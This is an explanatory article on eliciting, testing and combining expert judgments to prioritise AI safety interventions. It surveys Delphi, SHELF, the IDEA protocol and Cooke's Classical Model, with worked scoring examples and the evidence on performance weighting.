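# Expert judgment on which AI safety interventions matter most: how to elicit it, test it and combine it

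## What is calibrated expert judgment, and how is it collected?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophes such as an AI-assisted pandemic or a lasting loss of human control over them. An intervention is anything people do to lower the risk of such harm, such as a line of technical research, a safeguard on a model, a company practice or a public policy. Money and skilled people are scarce, so someone has to decide which interventions matter most.

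A funder with one large grant to make might have to choose among three proposals. One is for interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings to learn what it is computing. Another is for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a weapon. The third is for an incident reporting system, under which companies tell a regulator when something goes wrong. No experiment shows which of these would most reduce the chance of catastrophe, because the catastrophe has not happened and the funder cannot rerun history with the grant going to a different proposal each time. Records of the harm AI has already caused are also sparse. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give this shortage of data as their reason for taking many of their numbers from experts.

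Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining experts' judgments, usually as probabilities or ranges, on quantities that data cannot determine. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, distinguish it from asking one expert for a best guess and from informally canvassing colleagues. The organisers define the questions carefully, test them, train the experts to state probabilities, and document how they collected and combined the answers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise the practice in 1975. That attempt revealed large differences between experts, which raised the problem of how to check and combine their answers.

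Colson and Cooke consider the method ideal for questions like the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which can be measured in theory but not in practice, and where experts can reason from related measurements. Expert opinion is unnecessary on the speed of light, which physicists can measure, and unsuitable for predicting how a god would behave, since no science bears on it. The funder's question only partly fits the ideal. There are related measurements, but the effect of a research programme on catastrophic risk also depends on what companies and governments choose to do, and Colson and Cooke caution that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour.

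### Calibration and informativeness

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often things turn out true. If an expert is well calibrated, events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Assessing calibration takes many answers, because a single answer provides little evidence of it.

Calibration alone is not very useful. Suppose two forecasters answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and 30 of the answers turn out to be yes. Anna says 30% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely. Ben says 95% on 40 of the questions, of which 18 turn out to be yes, and 5% on the other 60, of which 12 do. He is so overconfident that anyone who bet at his odds would lose money. Still, the events he rated likely happened more than twice as often as the ones he rated unlikely, so his forecasts contain information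 that Anna's lack. A decision-maker wants forecasts that separate likely events from unlikely ones and are also well calibrated.

For quantities, experts usually give ranges. In a common format, the expert states her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Suppose the question is how many serious incidents AI companies will report to a national regulator next year, and she answers 20, 60 and 300. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is below 20, a 50% chance that it is below 60, and a 5% chance that it is above 300. Her 90% range is therefore 20 to 300. The range need not be symmetrical around the middle figure, and hers extends further above 60 than below it because she thinks a very high number of reports is more plausible than a very low one.

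If an expert is calibrated, nine in ten of her 90% ranges will contain the truth. Her informativeness is how narrowly she concentrates her probability, compared with a flat distribution over the whole plausible range. Widening her ranges makes them more likely to contain the truth but less informative. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, give the example of a house that one person values at $480,000 to $520,000 and another at $200,000 to $800,000. If it sells for $525,000, only the wider range contains the price, but many buyers would still prefer to have had the narrower one.

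Colson and Cooke give the example of an expert who states ten 90% ranges. If she is well calibrated, she should expect one miss. Her chance of three or more misses through bad luck is 7%, of four or more about 1%, and of five or more about 0.2%. Ten questions can therefore expose a badly overconfident expert, but they can't show whether a few extra misses come from mild overconfidence or bad luck.

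### Why experts' ranges are too narrow

In practice, McKenzie and colleagues report, people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value only 30% to 60% of the time. To test whether knowledge helps, they asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals 40 questions, half about the university and half about the IT industry, so that each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident, because the experts' ranges were centred nearer the true value but were also narrower, which offset that advantage.

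The problem affects experts as well as students and laypeople. A chart by Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), reproduced in a National Academies presentation, shows that for over two decades the uncertainty ranges published with the recommended values for a physical constant did not include the best value measured since. Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 elicitations between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate.

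O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, is more cautious about what such figures show. Researchers who pick test questions may favour surprising facts, in which case a low hit rate partly reflects the choice of questions. O'Hagan also thinks that people cannot really judge a 95% range. Participants on a training course estimated how long a drive to Heathrow airport might take. Some gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others gave a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups' first answers averaged about 90 minutes. This was one small sample, but the result is consistent with people thinking of a range that seems very likely and giving it whatever percentage they are asked for.

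In the Classical Model, Roger Cooke's method of weighting experts by their answers to test questions, experts usually state the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. O'Hagan considers it unwise to rely on the 5th and 95th and prefers quartiles, the points that divide the expert's distribution into four equally likely parts. Quartiles have a drawback for catastrophic risk, because the decision-maker often cares about the extremes, and those then come from the curve the analyst fits afterwards.

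Besides overconfidence, people are prone to anchoring, in which a number they have just seen pulls their estimate towards it. O'Hagan asked about 180 course participants for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and for the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. Another bias is availability, which means judging by what comes easily to mind. For researchers, that tends to be recent work and their own. People also spread probability over whatever categories a form lists. When O'Hagan asked how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics, participants gave "less than 60" an average probability of 7.7% when it was a single category, and a total of 10.4% when the form split it in two. The sample was again small, but earlier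 experiments had found the same pattern. A questionnaire with six boxes for kinds of technical research and one for "policy" could well tilt the answers towards technical research simply because of its layout.

Experts may also want a particular answer to be true. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) call this motivational bias in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, written for the health-economics society ISPOR, and point out that it can arise without a formal conflict of interest. Someone who has spent ten years on interpretability is an obvious person to ask about it, but is also clearly prone to this bias.

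### The plain survey

The simplest procedure is to send every expert the same questions, have them answer alone, and average the results. The reference protocol of the UK's Medical Research Council is a careful version of this for health research. The organisers question each expert individually, preferably face to face, record their reasons, and give each expert's probability distribution equal weight. Soares and colleagues suggest using this protocol when a decision cannot wait.

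Experts who answer a survey separately can't defer to a famous colleague or give way to a loud one, but they may read the same question differently. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), 76 participants estimated 14 future quantities on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of crown-of-thorns starfish. The agencies that collect the data had checked the questions for clarity, but two were still ambiguous. Answers to those two varied widely, apparently because participants had interpreted them differently. The organisers discovered this only because they had planned a second round. In a one-shot survey, they would have averaged answers to different questions and reported the spread as disagreement about the reef.

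Verbal scales make this worse, because two experts can both call an intervention "very important" when one has in mind a tenth of the risk and the other a thousandth. Official assessments of the reef have mostly used grades from "very good" to "very poor", and Hemming and colleagues cite several critics who find such scales vague and liable to hide value judgments.

### Delphi

In a Delphi study, experts answer privately in rounds, without meeting, and often give reasons. After each round, the organisers send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and each expert may revise their own. In the classic form, the rounds continue until the group agrees, but there is no settled definition of agreement. Soares and colleagues found thresholds from 51% to 80% of respondents. The European Food Safety Authority adapted the method to probabilities by fixing the number of rounds in advance and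 averaging the experts' final probability distributions. In one study that used this version, three melanoma specialists estimated how often an advanced form of the disease spreads to the brain, saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and answered again.

Anonymity is meant to stop experts from deferring to status. A junior researcher can contradict a senior one without either knowing it, and can change her mind without losing face. But the experts see only that others disagree, and perhaps a sentence on why, and they cannot cross-examine anyone. Some will move towards the middle simply because it is the middle, and the narrowing spread of answers then looks like growing knowledge even though nobody has learned anything. Running the process remotely can also cause more ordinary problems. O'Hagan recounts that the Authority's first attempt at a probabilistic Delphi failed because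 the experts had been emailed detailed instructions and their answers showed that they had either not read or not understood them.

### The Sheffield method

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) instead has experts argue face to face, with the aim of agreeing on a single probability distribution. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it at the University of Sheffield. It is still in active use, and a new version of its software came out in April 2026.

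The organisers recruit about four to eight experts, avoiding people who will not listen or who would naturally defer to another expert. Before the meeting, they compile a dossier of the evidence, which the experts can add to, so that everyone has all of it fresh in mind and not just the parts they remember. The experts train on a practice question and agree on an exact definition of the quantity they will estimate.

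Each expert then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values. The facilitator tests these limits by asking the expert to imagine a report that the truth lies just outside them. If she would believe the report, her range is too narrow. She gives her median only after this test, choosing the value she thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below, and then gives her quartiles. This order is meant to guard against anchoring. Every number comes from the expert herself, and she picks the median with an anchor on each side, so their pulls should roughly cancel.

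The facilitator now reveals all the answers, and the group discusses why they differ. The experts then have to say what a "rational impartial observer" who had seen their answers and heard the whole discussion might reasonably believe, even if their own views still differ. The facilitator picks three values and asks what probability the observer would give to the true value being above or below each, then fits a curve to these probabilities and checks it with the group. O'Hagan reports that he has never seen a group fail to agree on these terms. This may be because the method works, or because experts find it easy to concede a point when they are speaking for an imaginary person.

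As in any meeting, a forceful person can dominate and a quiet one may say nothing. The wish to agree, which psychologists call groupthink, can also produce a distribution that is too narrow. The outcome depends almost entirely on the facilitator. O'Hagan describes a problem in one of his own workshops, a 2014 session for the UK Department of Health on how common long-term illness would be among people over 85 in 2035. The group gave a 20% probability to a rise of more than 4% in the rate, although only one of the five experts had individually put that probability below 25%. The written record left out the experts' reasons, and O'Hagan concedes that a reader will rightly wonder whether the figure is defensible. The method is also slow. The group spent the morning preparing and produced three distributions in the day.

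### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a compromise between Delphi and a meeting. It grew out of the Australian government's requests for better biosecurity advice, and its developers tested it in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) recommends 10 to 20 participants of varied age, background and specialism, on the grounds that credentials and reputation are poor guides to who will judge well.

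Participants first investigate on their own and submit private answers, which the organisers plot on a chart under code names. The group then discusses the answers by email, on a call or in person, with a facilitator who asks what could make the true value very high or very low. The discussion is meant to clarify wording and share evidence, and participants don't have to agree. Each participant then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these estimates using a formula.

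The protocol's other distinctive part is the four-step question. For each quantity the participant states, in this order:

1. the lowest value that is realistically plausible;
2. the highest value that is realistically plausible;
3. her best guess;
4. how confident she is, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values.

The extremes come first so that she thinks about unusual cases before she has a best guess to cling to. She picks her own confidence level because people seem to do this better than they produce a range to order. To make the ranges comparable, the analyst then stretches or shrinks them all to one level, usually 80% or 90%. With a best guess *B*, limits *L* and *U*, stated confidence *C* and target level *S*, the new limits are

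*B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*  and  *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*.

Someone who gives a lowest value of 10, a highest of 50, a best guess of 20 and 60% confidence gets an 80% range of about 7 to 60. Stretching the range linearly is a convenience, and participants who dislike the result can change their numbers in the second round.

The evidence for the four steps is mixed. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested them on epidemiologists and ecologists. Pooled over three small studies, the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but much better than earlier research had found. The four-step question also tended to do better than a version in which the organisers set the confidence level. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction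 on judgment accuracy*, tested the order of the steps in three experiments with members of the public. Asking for the limits before the best guess made no significant difference to accuracy in eight of nine comparisons. It also didn't improve the ranges, which contained the true value between 62% and 67% of the time when standardised to 80%. These studies give some support for letting people choose their confidence level, but little for asking for the limits first. An analyst who uses the four-step question should still expect the ranges to be too narrow.

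The discussion round is more clearly useful, because it lets experts correct outlying answers themselves. In the reef exercise, one group estimated the average number of starfish that divers would count per two-minute tow. One participant's answer was so far above the rest that the group's average came to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. With a plain survey, the analyst would have had to either keep the 10.16 or discard an expert's answer on her own authority.

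IDEA can fail when remote participants drop out. In the reef study, 76 people completed the first round and 58 completed the second. Results from small groups are also still sensitive to an outlier who will not revise their estimate. The standard questions don't specify whether the "best guess" is a mean, a median or a mode, so deriving a full probability distribution from the answers requires further assumptions. IDEA's developers also disagree with SHELF's about when experts should see background material. SHELF's experts read the dossier before they answer, to counter availability bias. Hemming and colleagues advise holding background material back until after the first round, because experts may anchor on it. Both concerns are reasonable, and no study settles which problem is worse.

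### Combining by discussion or by formula

A funder usually needs one distribution for each intervention, so somebody has to merge the experts' answers. In SHELF, the experts do this through discussion. In the plain survey, IDEA and the food authority's version of Delphi, an analyst uses a formula.

The choice of formula affects whether the combined result shows that experts disagree. Suppose one expert is sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 10, and another is sure that it lies between 90 and 100. If the analyst averages the lower limits and then the upper limits, as is usual in IDEA, the combined range is 45 to 55, where neither expert thinks the truth can be. If the analyst averages the probabilities instead, the result has two humps, one for each expert. Hemming and colleagues defend averaging the limits as quick and easy to explain, but acknowledge that it performed poorly compared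 with averaging fitted distributions in large cross-validation studies.

O'Hagan objects to all formulas because they produce a belief that neither the experts nor the analyst holds, whereas a SHELF distribution at least represents the belief of an imaginary observer. This argument will not persuade a funder who cares mainly about whether the numbers are right. But O'Hagan says it is not possible to name the most accurate procedure, because a fair trial would need many genuine experts, randomly assigned to different procedures, answering many questions whose answers later became known. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, report that IDEA did well against a simple average and a prediction market on geopolitical events. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the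 Classical Method and SHELF*, compare equal weighting, the Classical Model and SHELF, but only on a single clinical trial.

No procedure is clearly best, so the choice depends on what the answer is for. Writing about health care, Soares and colleagues lean towards procedures in which experts talk and reach a consensus when evidence is thin, because each expert can draw on what the others know. When the purpose is to decide what further research to commission, they warn against consensus, since it can hide disagreement that research might resolve. Both pieces of advice apply to the funder with three proposals, who has little evidence and is deciding what research to commission. A procedure like IDEA, in which experts discuss the question partway through and give their final answers privately, is a sensible default for that case, provided the funder sees the individual answers as well as the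 average.

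## How are experts weighted by their answers to test questions?

The formulas described so far usually give every expert the same say. Cooke's Classical Model gives more say to experts who do well on a test. Each expert answers two kinds of question. The target questions are the ones the study exists to answer. The calibration questions come from the experts' field, and the organisers know the true answers or soon will, while the experts do not. The organisers score each expert on the calibration questions, turn the scores into weights, and use the weights to combine the answers to the target questions. (Whether this makes the combined answers more accurate is the subject of the next section.)

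An expert's score in the model depends on her calibration (termed "statistical accuracy") and her informativeness, so she can do well without knowing any of the answers.

### Statistical accuracy

For each of *N* calibration questions, the expert states her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins: below the 5th percentile, between the 5th and the 50th, between the 50th and the 95th, and above the 95th. If her probabilities are right, the true answers fall into the bins with probabilities

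*p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The analyst counts how many true answers actually fell into each bin and divides by *N*, which gives the observed shares *s* = (*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄). The gap between the observed shares and the stated probabilities is

*I*(*s*, *p*) = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄),

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty bin adds nothing. The gap is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge.

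Chance alone will produce some gap, so the analyst has to work out how surprising this one is. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which describes how far counts in four bins differ from their expected values by chance. The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as hers if her probabilities were right. A score near zero means bad luck is a poor explanation for her results.

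Suppose two experts each answer ten calibration questions. Expert A's true answers fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across the bins. The ideal would be 0.5, 4.5, 4.5, 0.5, so this is as close as whole numbers allow. Her shares are (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), which gives

*I* = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.139 − 0.094 ≈ 0.044.

Multiplying by 2*N* = 20 gives 0.89. A chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 0.89 about 83% of the time, so her statistical accuracy is 0.83.

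For Expert B, four of the ten true answers fall below her 90% ranges, one between the bottom of the range and her median, two between her median and the top of the range, and three above it. Seven are therefore outside her 90% ranges, when she should have expected one. Her gap is 1.057. Multiplying it by 20 gives 21.1, which corresponds to a statistical accuracy of about 0.0001.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviews 49 studies with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts scored below 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis.

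### Informativeness

To measure how narrowly an expert concentrates her probability, the analyst needs a full distribution for each question, but the expert has supplied only three percentiles. The analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, if known, and extends it at each end, usually by 10% of its length. Within this range, the analyst spreads the expert's probability evenly inside each bin, so as to add as little as possible to what she said.

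Let *r*ₖ be the fraction of the whole range that bin *k* covers. A flat distribution would give the bin probability *r*ₖ, while the expert gives it *p*ₖ. Her informativeness on one question is

*p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄),

and her overall score is the average over the questions. If the experts' answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, the analyst does the same on a logarithmic scale.

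*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives examples for quantities between 0 and 100%. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. One who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, so halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score. But an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 also scores about 1.15, despite her wide range, because she puts 45% of her probability between 15 and 17.

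The range depends on everyone's answers, so an expert's informativeness score partly depends on who else is on the panel, and analysts can't strictly compare scores across studies. The score also has almost nothing to do with accuracy, because anyone can get a high one by putting her three percentiles close together.

### From scores to weights

An expert's weight, before the analyst rescales all the weights to sum to 1, is

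*w* = statistical accuracy × informativeness, if her statistical accuracy is at least *α*,

and zero otherwise, where *α* is a cut-off.

Suppose Expert A has an information score of 1 and Expert B has a score of 3. Without a cut-off, A's weight is 0.83 × 1 = 0.83 and B's is 0.0001 × 3 = 0.0003. After rescaling, A has 99.96% of the total weight.

B cannot make up the difference by narrowing her ranges further. To match A, she would need an informativeness of more than 8,000. Halving the width of her ranges raises her informativeness by only about 0.6, so she would have to halve them more than ten thousand times, and each halving would risk leaving more true answers outside. Cooke intended the score to work this way. He notes in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) that informativeness within a panel typically varies by a factor of less than 3, while statistical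 accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude. Informativeness therefore matters mainly when comparing experts with similar statistical accuracy.

Some other scoring rules do let experts make up for misses by giving narrower ranges. Cooke's example is the continuous ranked probability score, which forecasters have used for COVID-19 predictions. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One expert spreads her probability evenly from 0 to 0.7, and another spreads hers evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. The truth falls outside the first expert's range 30% of the time and outside the second's 60% of the time, but their expected scores are the same.

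The cut-off encourages honesty because it ensures that, in the long run, an expert maximises her expected score only by stating what she really believes. The theory does not determine the level of the cut-off, and Cooke describes three ways to choose it. The analyst can set it so low that everyone gets some weight, set it at a conventional threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01, or optimise it.

To optimise, the analyst tries each expert's accuracy score as the cut-off, combines the experts who pass, and scores the combination on the calibration questions as if it were another expert. The cut-off that gives the combination the highest product of accuracy and informativeness wins. Suppose an Expert C joins the panel with an accuracy of 0.39 and an informativeness of 1.5. There are then three candidates:

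| Cut-off | A's weight | B's weight | C's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 or lower | 58.3% | 0.02% | 41.7% |
| 0.39 | 58.3% | 0 | 41.7% |
| 0.83 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Which of them wins depends on how well each combination's own percentiles fit the ten true answers.

Optimising the cut-off often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* describes 11 fisheries experts who answered 15 calibration questions about Lake Erie, such as the biomass of walleye in 2011 and the share of fish in the diet of yellow perch. Expert 6 was more informative than Expert 4 (1.38 against 0.86) but far less accurate (0.000002 against 0.76), so before any cut-off her weight was about 250,000 times smaller. Optimising gave Expert 4 all the weight. Two other experts had slightly higher products of accuracy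 and informativeness, but the cut-off excluded them because it applies to accuracy alone, and Expert 4 was the most accurate.

Only one of the 11 carp experts was given any weight, but Cooke argues that experts with zero weight are not rejected, because a smaller group already captures what they had to contribute. They also help to set the range for each question. Hanea and Nane describe a panel on ice sheets in which removing one zero-weight expert would have cut the combination's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3. However, nine of the 11 carp experts scored above 0.05, and much of the difference between their scores could have been luck. A funder who wants to hear from everyone who is not clearly miscalibrated has good reason to prefer a fixed threshold.

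An analyst could also skip the scores and search directly for the weights that make the combination perform best. Cooke rejects this because those weights generally don't reflect how well individual experts did. The experts' influence would look haphazard, and they could try to manipulate the weights by slanting their answers.

The weights described so far are global, meaning that an expert has the same weight on every question. Item-specific weights use her informativeness on the question at hand instead of her average. An expert who knows a lot about dangerous-capability evaluations and little about regulation can give narrower ranges on evaluations, which increases her weight there. This works only if she can tell which questions she knows less about. Hanea and Nane re-analysed 74 studies and found that item-specific weights produced a more informative combination than global weights 57%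 of the time, but a more accurate one only 21% of the time. They measured this on the same questions that had set the weights. Cooke thinks that item-specific weights do better when experts have had more training in stating probabilities, though he calls the evidence anecdotal.

### Why average distributions and not percentiles?

The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. The combined probability for any interval is the sum of each expert's probability multiplied by that expert's weight. Averaging the experts' percentiles is quicker, but it is a different calculation.

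Like averaging the limits in IDEA, this can produce a range that neither expert believes. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, 90% ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11 become 5 to 6. The width of the averaged range is the average width of the experts' ranges, however far apart those ranges are, so it doesn't show that the experts disagree.

Averaging experts' medians can also distort the central estimate. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, because a few very high answers pulled it up. The median of the averaged distributions was close to 200.

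*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2023) compared averaging experts' percentiles with averaging their distributions in 49 studies. Averaged percentiles had a statistical accuracy below 0.05 in 28 studies. Averaged distributions fell below 0.05 in 2 studies with equal weights and in 3 with performance weights.

Averaging experts' percentiles may give a better forecast than averaging their probability distributions. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that the two methods give the same mean and that averaging percentiles always gives the narrower forecast. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, note that averaged distributions can be too wide. This is a problem when the experts are already well calibrated, because averaging adds their disagreement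 to ranges that were wide enough. Most experts' ranges are too narrow, though, so the extra width usually helps.

### What makes a good calibration question?

The weights are only useful if doing well on the calibration questions predicts doing well on the target questions, so the two sets of questions should be as alike as possible. Hanea and Nane rank calibration questions by whether they cover the same subject as the target questions or a neighbouring one, and by whether they concern the future or the past. The best are predictions about the same subject. In a study of vaccination rates in 2030, for example, the organisers might ask about figures due in an official report the following month. Past data on the same subject and predictions about a neighbouring one are reasonable, while past data on a neighbouring subject are a last resort.

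Sometimes the test questions have to be about a related subject. One study was about the effect of a parasite on a species of oyster it had only just begun to infect. There were no data on that combination, so the organisers used test questions about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species.

When test questions use past data, the answers must be hard to look up, so organisers often use official figures that nobody has published yet. If the study is remote and the answers already exist, Hanea and Nane advise having a facilitator on a call with each expert while she answers. They also advise giving calibration questions the same format as the target questions, because skill at one kind of judgment may not carry over to another. In a couple of studies, experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging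 how strongly quantities were related. The questions should require an expert to weigh several sources of uncertainty, as she will for the target questions, rather than test her memory.

Writing test questions takes knowledge of the field, so the organisers usually need help from one or two specialists, who then can't serve on the panel. Cooke and colleagues suggest starting from the target question and imagining the experiment that would answer it with unlimited time and money. This often brings to mind similar measurements that someone has made but not published. Finding suitable questions is one of the main obstacles to weighting experts this way in alignment research.

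### How many calibration questions are enough?

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten test questions. Hanea and Nane now argue for at least 15 if the workshop lasts a day or more and there are no more than 35 target questions. Williams and colleagues cite the decision analyst Robert Clemen's view that Cooke's model probably needs more than ten to work well. Asking more test questions distinguishes better between the experts but also tires them.

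With ten questions, the score is coarse:

| True answers in the four bins | Outside the 90% range | 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*) | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 5 | 10.62 | 0.01 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 7 | 21.13 | 0.0001 |

With ten questions, nobody can score more than 0.83, because a perfect score of 1 would require a fractional number of true answers in each bin. A perfect score is possible only with at least 20 questions. Small changes in the experts' answers also have large effects on the score. Hanea and Nane imagine two experts who give identical answers, except that four of the second expert's medians are exactly right. A true answer that equals the median counts as falling in the bin below it, so her four bins contain 1, 6, 2 and 1 true answers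 instead of 1, 4, 4 and 1, and she scores 0.39 instead of 0.83. She would get less than half the first expert's weight, even though her answers were closer to the truth.

The test is also lenient. An expert who misses on four of ten questions, which is very unlikely to be bad luck, can still score 0.10 and pass the usual threshold. This is partly because the chi-square curve is a poor approximation for so few questions. A common rule of thumb is that every bin should have an expected count of at least five. With ten questions, the expected count in each outer bin is 0.5, so meeting the rule would take 100 questions.

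Even a perfectly calibrated expert's score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Hanea and Nane therefore warn against reading much into the difference between two respectable scores. Yet the weighting formula gives an expert who scores 0.8 twice the weight of an equally informative one who scores 0.4. Cooke defends ten questions as a compromise that detects only large differences between experts, and argues that panels usually contain such differences. Ten questions are plenty to distinguish experts like A and B, but too few to rank A against C reliably.

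Adding questions helps less if their answers share a common cause. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, describes a study of political violence in which eight of the 21 calibration questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. A worldwide surge in terrorism that year would have pushed many of the true answers above the experts' medians at once. An expert who had failed to foresee the surge would look badly calibrated overall. In Calleo's simulations with 20 questions and a strong common cause, 18% to 25% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when about 5% should have. In the political violence study and two others like it, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the estimate depends on how the analyst models the dependence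 between questions.

The simplest correction is to replace *N* in the formula with this smaller effective number. A better solution is to choose questions whose answers don't share a cause. Ten questions about next year's AI benchmark scores, for instance, would mostly test whether an expert had correctly guessed how fast models would improve.

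## Does weighting experts by performance improve accuracy?

Writing good calibration questions takes a lot of work, which is only worthwhile if weighted answers are better than a simple average. Researchers have argued about whether they are since *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) released the data from 45 studies that had used the Classical Model. The studies had panels of 4 to 77 experts and used 5 to 55 calibration questions.

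In nearly all of them, the performance-weighted combination scored better than equal weighting on the calibration questions, but analysts had used those same questions to set the weights. This in-sample comparison overstates the benefit of performance weighting, especially when the analyst has chosen the cut-off that gives the best score on those questions.

### Clemen's criticism and Cooke's reply

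Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested performance weights on questions that had not been used to set them. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to answer the missing question. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in nine of the 14 studies in his non-random sample. If the two methods were equally good, it would do at least that well about one time in five. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, applied the same test to 40 studies and found no significant difference, although their earlier analysis of 28 studies had found a significant advantage for performance weighting.

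Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen had raised. He took the 13 panels with at least 16 calibration questions, split each panel's questions in half, and used each half to set the experts' weights for the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons, though each panel's two comparisons used the same experts.

Cooke also argued that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Removing a question gives more weight to the experts who did badly on it, and the analyst then uses those weights to combine the answers to that question. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives it an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so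 they get equal weight, and the combined probability of heads is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined probability of heads rises to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the omitted tail. Leaving out a head likewise gives heads only 32%, so the combination does badly on all ten tosses.

The example is extreme because the experts are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions and the tosses split evenly. But Colson and Cooke point out that removing one question from a real study can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more. This makes Clemen's test unreliable, and it means the weights in a real study can depend heavily on which questions the organisers asked.

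Clemen also asked whether the model encourages experts to answer each question honestly. It encourages honesty only over the whole set of answers, and only in the long run. Colson and Cooke defend scoring answers as a set. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses. If the analyst scores each toss separately and adds up the scores, the expert gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times.

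### Testing the weights on new questions

Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance*, ran a much larger out-of-sample test of the Classical Model. They used some of a study's questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, and repeated this for every possible split, which gives 1,022 splits for a study with ten questions. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 45 of 62 studies, and its median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions are not independent, because the splits reuse the same answers many times. Some of the 62 studies were also parts of a larger study with the same experts.

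If the analyst uses few questions to set the weights, the weights are erratic, but if few questions remain for the test, it can barely tell a good combination of expert judgments from a bad one. Colson and Cooke chose to use 80% of the questions to set the weights, which then resemble those of the full study. With ten questions, the analyst sets weights using each of the 45 possible sets of eight, scores each resulting combination on the remaining two questions, and averages the scores.

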